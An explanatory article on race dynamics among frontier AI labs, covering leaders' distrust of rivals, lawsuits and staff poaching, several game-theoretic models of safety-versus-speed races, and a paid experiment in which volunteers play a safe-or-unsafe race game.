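# Race dynamics between frontier AI labs: distrust of rival leaders, pressure to slow them, and hiring away their staff

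## The labs, their leaders and the question

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. They include a handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones. The American labs are mostly working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and they compete for the researchers, chips, customers and capital they expect to need. Their leaders know one another well. Several have worked together, and some have opposed each other in court. At different times, they have justified competing by saying that a particular rival would be dangerous if it reached AGI first.

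That history raises the questions of whether distrust of a rival drives the race or merely accompanies it, and how that distrust affects cooperation on safety. One might expect people who agree that a technology is dangerous to work together to reduce the danger.

### The labs in December 2026

Five American labs matter most here. In order of founding they are:

| Lab | Founding | Who runs it now |
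|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Koray Kavukcuoglu (daily operations), with Hassabis as chair |
| OpenAI | 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others | Dario Amodei |
| SpaceXSI | 2023, as xAI: Elon Musk and 11 researchers | Elon Musk |
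| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025: Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang | Alexandr Wang, under Zuckerberg |

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and now has a for-profit arm. Altman is its chief executive and Brockman is its president. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

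Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to Gizmodo. Suleyman, one of the lab's three founders, now runs Microsoft's AI division. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) set out new roles for the lab's leaders in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. He is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive himself, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Demis Hassabis steps down from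 Google DeepMind CEO role*. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab from day to day. It still matters somewhat for a study of distrust, because Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders feared, no longer manages the work they feared, though he still speaks for the lab in public.

Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models, has had three names in 2026. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February, and xAI became SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). By the end of that month SpaceX was recruiting business partners under the new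 name (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). Older court papers and news stories call the company xAI or SpaceXAI.

Meta rebuilt its AI work around hiring Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put $14 billion into Scale AI, the data-labeling company Wang founded, and Wang now heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). The sums involved make it hard for Meta to back out. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, put Meta's bet at more than $100 billion and reported a warning from its chief financial officer that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

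### Racing, and two ways of slowing down

Race dynamics are the way each developer's choices about speed and safety respond to what it expects rivals to do. These expectations matter so much because leads, the gaps in capability or in months between one developer and the next, are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that spends two months on a safety test can therefore lose its place.

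In a race to the bottom, rivals cut safety work one after another because each fears falling behind. Suppose that two labs each plan two months of testing, and that lab A expects to release its model one month before lab B. If B drops its tests, it will release a month before A. If A then drops its tests too, it regains its one-month lead, and both models are released untested. This can start even if B cuts nothing, as long as A expects it to, so A's opinion of the people who run B could matter a good deal. Rivals might also copy a leader's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

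People who call for AI to slow down may mean either of two things. Slowing one rival means delaying a single competitor while others carry on, usually to change who is ahead. In a joint slowdown, several developers slow down together, which delays them all and should leave their order roughly unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because a leader who wants to stop one competitor can use the language of general caution. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point*, from February 2026, illustrated the ambiguity with a jab at Musk, remarking that he wants AI deployment to slow down unless he is the one in charge. A lab can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026.

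### Distrust of intentions and distrust of competence

A leader can think a rival is dangerous for two reasons. He may distrust its intentions and expect it to misuse the power that a working, obedient AGI would give it. Or he may doubt that the rival is competent enough to keep control of the technology, whatever it intends.

Musk has often feared his rivals' intentions. He was preoccupied with the prospect that Hassabis and his corporate superiors would dominate the world's most powerful technology, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, an account of his lawsuit against OpenAI. In that suit he argued that nobody should trust Altman and Brockman with a for-profit AI company. Musk runs one himself, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers she suspected that some people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands." Her remark points to a weakness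 in distrust as a reason for competing, since every leader can distrust the others' intentions and none can easily prove his own good character.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more about competence. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers choose to do. In his account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. The misuse he discusses is by outsiders, such as a customer who gets help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer whose poor safeguards allow this has been careless, so this complaint is also about competence. Differences in temperament add to such doubts. In its account of the feuds, Axios roughly sorted the chief executives into researchers,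 who see AI as a fragile long-term project that needs caution, and entrepreneurs, who want to move fast, and placed Altman and Musk among the entrepreneurs. These categories are a journalist's shorthand, but it is easy to see how someone in one camp might come to think the other reckless.

Labs have reason to act differently depending on whether they distrust a rival's competence or its intentions. A lab that doubts only a rival's competence benefits whenever the rival becomes more careful. It therefore has reason to share its safety research with that rival and to want a joint slowdown, which would give everyone time to improve their methods. A lab that doubts the rival's intentions fears that the rival will build AGI and keep perfect control of it. Extra time helps that lab only if it changes who wins, and the lab will probably doubt the rival's promise to slow down. Formal models of the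 race use the term "enmity" for how much a developer loses if a rival wins safely. Enmity therefore represents distrust of intentions, while distrust of competence affects the modeled probability that the rival's victory ends in disaster.

Leaders mix the two when they speak, and one person can believe both about the same rival. It is still useful to ask whether better safety work by the accused would answer a particular accusation.

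### Three responses

Leaders who distrust a rival have mainly responded by building a competing lab, hiring the rival's staff, or trying to slow the rival down through lawsuits and other means. According to Axios, Altman and Musk started OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis could. In February 2026, Musk had two suits running against Altman, one over OpenAI's abandonment of its nonprofit model and one over monopolizing markets.

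Each response can make the feared outcome more likely. A new lab gives everyone, including its founders, one more competitor to worry about. Hiring away a careless rival's safety researchers leaves that rival with fewer people to catch its mistakes. A company that loses three months to litigation may try to make up the time by testing less. These are reasons to expect harm to safety, but they do not establish that harm occurred. The new lab may instead set a better example, and the researchers may do better work at their new employer.

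### The causal claim and the evidence for it

The claim to be tested is that a leader's distrust of a particular rival causes him to do things he would not otherwise do, and that those things speed up the race and make cooperation on safety harder. The first part is the hardest to test, because it requires knowing whether the same leader would have founded the lab, made the hire or brought the suit if someone he trusted had been running the rival.

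There are at least four other explanations for the same behavior, and the most obvious is money. Brockman testified that he had agreed with OpenAI's original promise to benefit humanity free of the need for financial returns, and that his stake in its for-profit arm may now be worth more than $20 billion.

According to Quartz, an earlier essay by Amodei argued that AI is so valuable that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, distrust of lab leaders comes almost entirely from the position they hold, and replacing Musk or Altman with somebody more agreeable would change little.

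China is a further reason to hurry, and could make a leader feel obliged to race even if they trusted every American competitor. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments allows. Berkowitz (2026) also stressed this limit in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Finally, competition may produce the distrust rather than result from it, since companies selling similar products to the same customers can dislike each other whatever they believe about AGI. Early in 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial that mocked OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman called it "dishonest." Axios connected the quarrel to the rising cost of staying competitive and the pressure to show returns.

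Five kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they differ in what they can show about motive. Formal models can show that, under stated assumptions, distrust is enough to make rational developers take more risk, but not that any real leader fits those assumptions. Experiments can show how volunteers behave when a researcher changes the rules or stakes of a race game, but not whether executives with fortunes and long personal histories would behave the same way.

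Private documents, mostly emails and notes that courts forced people to disclose, are the best evidence of motive because they weren't written for the public. But they were usually written to someone, and a person who wants a colleague's money or help has reason to play up a fear the colleague already has. Lawyers also choose which documents a jury sees.

Public statements show what leaders want others to believe about their reasons. When the heads of several labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that favor them. Berkowitz, who reported the exchange, wrote that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's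 only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. Neither observation shows that the leaders were insincere, because sincere and calculating leaders could have published the same statements.

Actions are harder to fake than words because they require giving something up, but the same action can have several motives. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI, and then joined Meta in August 2026. His moves show that rivals wanted him, but not whether Meta wanted his skills, wanted OpenAI to be without them, or both. The motives for founding a lab are no clearer. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left that same month to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. He said that a team outside a public company has more room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's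 financial interest, an explanation rather like those of the founders of earlier breakaway labs. Yet Nolan reported that Alphabet, the company he was leaving, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

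## What formal models of a race predict about distrust

The builder of a formal model specifies what each developer wants, knows and can do, so nobody has to guess at motives. The builder then uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out what a rational developer would choose. A solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

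### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later papers on AI races extend or dispute its model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise works as intended. The losers' precautions don't affect that probability.

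In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4, a team regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the model.

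Enmity in this sense is broader than dislike. A company that expects to earn nothing if its rival wins has a high e even if it admires the people who run the rival. The model can therefore show what happens when a company has much to lose from a rival's victory, but it cannot distinguish distrust of the rival's intentions from an ordinary wish for the prize.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts second place, it expects (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. To overtake, the follower needs the higher score, so it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

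s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader who wants to stay in front must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ/e. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity. The follower never overtakes, but the leader gives up safety because the follower would overtake if it did not.

When teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and the leading team takes no precautions, however mild the enmity. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which means that even the smallest cut in safety guarantees victory between equals. In real research, such a small cut would not guarantee victory.

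### Slowing the leader and hiring its staff

If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity, e, is also 0.4, the follower gets 0.6 by staying behind a completely safe leader and slightly less than 0.6 by overtaking, so it stays behind and there is no risk. If e is 0.8, staying behind a completely safe leader gets the follower only 0.2, so overtaking is far better. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. The teams' abilities are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from enmity.

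Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss sabotage or recruitment, but both amount to changes in the lead, and their formula gives the result.

| Change | New lead | Risk if e = 0.4 | Risk if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| Leader slowed by 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| Leader slowed by 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Leader slowed by 0.6 | 0.2, order reversed | 50% | 75% |
| Leader slowed by 0.8 | 0.4, order reversed | 0% | 50% |
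| Follower hires 0.1 from leader | 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| Leader hires 0.1 from follower | 0.6 | 0% | 25% |
| Leader hires 0.2 from follower | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

With e at 0.8, slowing the leader by 0.2 raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Even if the follower fears the leader, this small delay leaves the follower worse off by its own standards. Its chance of a safe outcome, worth 0.2 to it, falls from 50% to 25%, so its average payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

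The follower gains only if it slows the leader enough to overtake it. Its expected payoff recovers to 0.1 once it has slowed the leader by 0.48. It then leads by 0.08 and has a 10% chance of winning safely, which brings the full payoff of 1. The risk of disaster at that point is 90%, and the risk does not fall back to the original 50% until the leader has been slowed by 0.8. Slowing the leader by between 0.48 and 0.8 therefore benefits the follower but makes disaster more likely than if the leader had not been slowed at all. The same calculation applies to cases such as a 2018 plea, now in the court record, to slow Hassabis down.

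In this model, hiring a rival's staff changes the lead twice as much as slowing the rival by the same amount, because one team gains the capability the other loses. A follower that hires 0.1 of capability away from the leader halves the lead and raises the risk to 75%. If the leader instead hires the same amount from the follower, the risk falls to 25%, whatever the leader's reasons for hiring.

That conclusion assumes that researchers contribute as much after the move as before and that the raid leaves enmity unchanged. Real hiring could easily violate both assumptions. Suppose e starts at 0.4, so there is no risk, and the leader angers the follower enough to double e to 0.8 by hiring away staff who contribute 0.1 to capability. The lead grows to 0.6, but the risk rises from zero to 25%. The model also assumes that staff add only to capability, so it omits the possibility that losing a safety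 researcher makes a team less able to prevent accidents at any speed.

A joint slowdown doesn't change the leader's lead, so in this model it doesn't change the risk. But no time passes in the model, so it leaves out the safety research that a slowdown would allow. An agreement would still help if it reduced enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

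Bova and colleagues model a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, as one way to reduce enmity. If developers pledge a share τ and regard the donation as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In the example with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, halving the enmity removes the risk. If d is 0.4, that takes a pledge of 62.5% of the winnings. They find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, provided that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

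The clause works by reducing the winner's prize, so it suits enmity over money. A share of the profits does little to reassure a leader who fears what a rival would do with power. That leader may also doubt that the rival would pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Information and the number of teams

So far both teams have known exactly where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They then average the risk over all the capabilities that chance might deal out. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

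| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A small cut in safety then gives a team only a slightly better chance of winning, and makes winning more dangerous. If a team knows its rival is close behind, however, it knows exactly when it has to cut safety. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on enmity (e) and on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% under private knowledge and 42% under public knowledge.

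More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, adding a third team to the table's two-team case raises the risk from 42% to 53%. This is a reason not to found a new lab out of distrust of the existing ones. The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

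A founder could answer that his lab would be safer than the others, or friendlier to them. The model cannot test that answer because it assumes every team has the same enmity and the same tradeoff between safety and speed. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot see and respond to what the others did.

### Safe and unsafe play in a repeated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of development. In each round, a player acts either SAFE, which costs a little and moves the player at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves the player at a higher speed s. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize B, and players who finish together split it. A player who has always acted UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one who did so half the time runs half that risk. Players also earn a small amount each round, which an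 UNSAFE player forfeits if caught.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than reason perfectly. Each player follows one of three strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, or conditionally SAFE, which means starting SAFE and then repeating the opponent's last move.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, so those earnings can be ignored. In the model's example, UNSAFE players move at speed s = 1.5. With payoffs counted as shares of the prize per round at the safe pace, two SAFE players get 0.5 each. Two UNSAFE players finish 1.5 times as fast and get 0.75 each, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would therefore both be better off playing SAFE whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/s, or about 33%.

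But individual players do not switch to SAFE at 33%, because an UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one takes the whole prize at 1.5 times the pace. Imitation favors SAFE only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Above the same threshold, SAFE is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. Between 33% and 78%, the players would all do better if everyone were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. Adding the conditional strategy doesn't change these thresholds.

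When AGI is a long way off, the small earnings matter most and safe strategies prevail. With a million rounds to go, Han and colleagues find conditions in which the players would gain from taking more risk than they do. A lab leader who expects AGI in two years therefore faces different incentives from one who expects it in thirty, even if both have the same rivals and the same opinion of them.

Below the lower limit of 33%, UNSAFE play is best for the developers. People outside the race would bear part of a disaster and win no prize, so they might well see a 30% risk differently. The model leaves out their losses. In the main version, only the reckless player suffers the disaster. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the players share the damage, but the "social welfare" they calculate is still the players' average payoff.

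The game also has a large population in which any player may meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the players in networks instead. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of competitors, the results were almost unchanged. Unsafe play fell markedly when a few players had very many connections and most had few. That is encouraging for an industry with a few central companies and many minor ones, but less so for the leading labs, which all compete with one another and so resemble the fully connected group, where the dilemma is not reduced. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test of such a game on human volunteers.

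### How much trust cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would let companies escape such a trap. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote it. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust between developers
- large shared gains if all cooperate
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not
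- small gains for a company that takes advantage of others' cooperation
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

Trust differs from the other four factors because it concerns what a company expects rather than what it gets. The SAFE/UNSAFE game shows how expectations and payoffs interact. At a 70% risk of disaster, a player facing a SAFE opponent gets 0.5 for playing SAFE and 0.45 for playing UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE opponent, it gets nothing for SAFE and 0.225 for UNSAFE. SAFE is therefore the better choice only if the player is at least 82% sure that its opponent will also play SAFE. At a 90% risk, being 18% sure is enough. At a 60% risk, no amount of trust helps, because the player gets more from UNSAFE against either kind of opponent.

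Trust therefore matters most in the middle range, where playing safe is the best reply to a safe rival but a bad reply to an unsafe one. Outside that range, a leader's opinion of his rivals makes little difference. This gives some support to the idea that replacing one lab leader with a more agreeable one would not necessarily slow the race.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit that it may not, since latecomers can learn from the pioneer's research and often do better. They also doubt that the race has an endpoint, and think companies may keep competing to stay ahead. Finally, they treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They use this as a worst case and don't believe it, but they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The warning applies to lab leaders too, since leaders who assume their rivals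 care only about winning have less reason to cooperate with them.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither defected. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, is among those who object that the comparison can fail when a disaster would hit everyone. A burglar who betrays his partner goes free, but a developer who wins by building an AI that nobody can control loses along with everyone else. If that outcome is likely enough, racing may be a mistake even for a selfish developer. The SAFE/UNSAFE game partly supports this objection. At a speed of 1.5, it is a true prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between 33% and 67%. Above 67%, a developer gains nothing by exploiting a safe rival.

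In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested the objection with a model of two states pursuing superintelligence. Each state can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C, where C can be arbitrarily large. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In one setting, a state that races wins 82% of the time against an equally capable rival that pauses.

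For equal rivals in that setting, where the winner takes everything (W = 1), their formulas give three cases. If the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, both pause. In between, either outcome is stable, and each state will pause only if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Trust." When the states are unequal, there can be a further outcome, in which the front-runner pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

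Roussel and colleagues assume that a disaster does more harm than victory does good, which departs less from Armstrong and colleagues' model than they suggest. Only the relative sizes of payoffs affect a rational choice, so on the older model's scale this assumption amounts to low enmity, with e = W/(1 + C). The two thresholds become e = 0.39 and e = 0.10. The new feature is that racing is a single large step with an uncertain result. This is why equal rivals can both pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas they abandon all precautions in Armstrong and colleagues'.

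The translation also shows that the objection is weakest against a leader who distrusts a rival's intentions so deeply that he thinks the rival's safe victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Telling him that everyone dies in a disaster will do little to persuade him. The objection works for developers who think a rival's safe victory would be much less bad.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers another reply, which does not depend on enmity. It considers a developer deciding whether to deploy AGI when a rival will deploy it otherwise. Suppose that AGI is worth 15, deploying it costs 10, it is safe with probability 0.9, and a disaster means a loss of 100 for everyone. Deploying is worth 13.5 − 10 − 10 = −6.5, while standing aside as the rival deploys is worth −10. The developer expects to lose either way but loses less by deploying first. If a disaster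 meant a loss of 1,000 instead, the figures would be −96.5 and −100, and the choice would be the same, because the expected loss from a disaster appears on both sides and cancels out. Tan calls the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region," and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

This result depends on the rival deploying regardless. If standing aside led the rival to stand aside too, it would be worth 0 instead of −10, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan accepts this, and contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of going first. Whether the size of the disaster matters therefore depends on whether a developer can still influence what its rival does.

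*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger is constant once a firm is ahead of safety research, and the outcome depends on two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1.

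Below 0.5, only racing is stable, and both firms are happy to race because the profits outweigh the danger to themselves. Above 1, they can keep pace with safety research, and an all-out race is no longer stable. Between 0.5 and 1, they may do either. Both would prefer to hold back together, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 if it slows for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once, a small difference but enough to keep a rational firm racing.

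The firms in this model race purely for profit, and neither dislikes the other or doubts its character, so evidence that labs are racing is not in itself evidence that distrust is the cause. A larger β, meaning fiercer commercial rivalry, lowers the first threshold and leaves the second unchanged. This widens the range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, rather than simply encouraging racing.

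Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for a while before releasing it. In part of the middle range, firms then keep cooperating only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. More information therefore helps here, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it hurts. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model use information to decide how much safety to give up in a single irreversible choice, while firms in the newer one use it to notice that a rival has stopped cooperating and respond.

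### Doubts about a rival's safety or willingness to stop

In most of these models, developers judge each other's safety correctly. Tan also examines a developer who believes it is safer than its rival. The cost of a shared disaster no longer cancels out of this developer's decision, because it thinks a disaster is less likely if it deploys first. Its incentive to go first grows by the cost of a disaster multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium."

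In this model, a developer that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to deploy first as the disaster it fears gets worse. Suppose the deployment cost is still 10, and the developer thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. If it thought its rival's was just as safe, it would deploy first once AGI was worth about 11. With a disaster that costs 50, the saviour premium is 5 and the threshold falls to about 5.6. With a disaster that costs 100, the threshold is zero, and the developer would deploy an AGI with no economic value to prevent its rival from deploying first.

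Doubts about a rival's competence may not be less harmful than doubts about its intentions, because a developer who thinks its rival careless has a reason to hurry if it cannot get a joint slowdown. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so by hurrying they give up some of the safety they were trying to protect. This reason for hurrying disappears if the rival becomes equally safe, so a developer could share its safety research instead.

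A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this doubt by assuming that each firm is either rational, and would stop if its rival did, or of a type that never stops. A firm that has stopped cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Once the danger is high enough, two rational firms would both like to stop, but each fears stopping while its rival keeps racing.

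The result depends on each firm's trust, meaning how likely it thinks the other is to be rational. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. When it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. In the model's numerical example, where the average delay is two units of time, trust is low below about 9% and high above about 17%. These thresholds are low because disaster comes so quickly in the example that continuing to race is worth little. If the danger were milder, a firm would need more confidence that its rival was rational before it stopped.

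Faster news about the rival can help or hurt, depending on how the firms plan to stop. If both plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on briefly to check that the other has stopped, and faster news adds to the temptation because checking takes less time. If one firm stops first in the hope that the other will follow, faster news helps because the other follows sooner. In the same example, when each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, stopping together works only if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, and stopping first works only if it takes less than about 0.6. Between those values, both firms race until disaster, so labs that trust each other this little could be worse off with a moderately fast inspector than with a slower one.

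## Experiments in which people play a race game

Volunteers in an experimental race have no investors and no history with their opponent, so their choices show how much racing the rules alone can produce. The Anh Han, who had helped devise the SAFE/UNSAFE game, and Elias Fernández Domingos had people play a version of it for money. They reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

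### The rules

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44% came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their choices.

Each player took the part of a company racing one anonymous competitor, with no way to communicate. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points, at 100 points to £2:

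| Your choice | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After each round, each player saw the other's choice and how far ahead or behind they were. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward it had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

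Choosing Unsafe earned more points in every round, and its risk came only at the end. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

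Players who stick to one choice throughout can expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones. But against a competitor who always plays Safe, a player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds, with a setback risk of only 7% when the maximum risk is 60%.

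### How one unsafe choice spreads

Suppose A and B are playing at a maximum risk of 60%. Both start with Safe and then copy the other's choice from the previous round, except that A tries Unsafe in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5 | 4.5 |
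| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | Unsafe | Safe | 7.5 | 7 |

B responds to A's move in round 3, A responds in turn in round 4, and they never both play Safe again. If the race ends after round 6, A wins with a 30% risk of a setback and can expect about 77 points, while B gets 7.6. If both had stayed Safe, each would have had 56.

Suppose A expects B to retaliate and so plays Unsafe in round 3 as well. The two then copy each other's Unsafe choice in every later round. A still wins by half a step, but its setback risk is now 50%. Its expected score is only 55.7 points, slightly less than if it had never started playing Unsafe, and B's is 9.6.

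### What the players responded to

In the real games, from round 2 onward, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results did not match their model.

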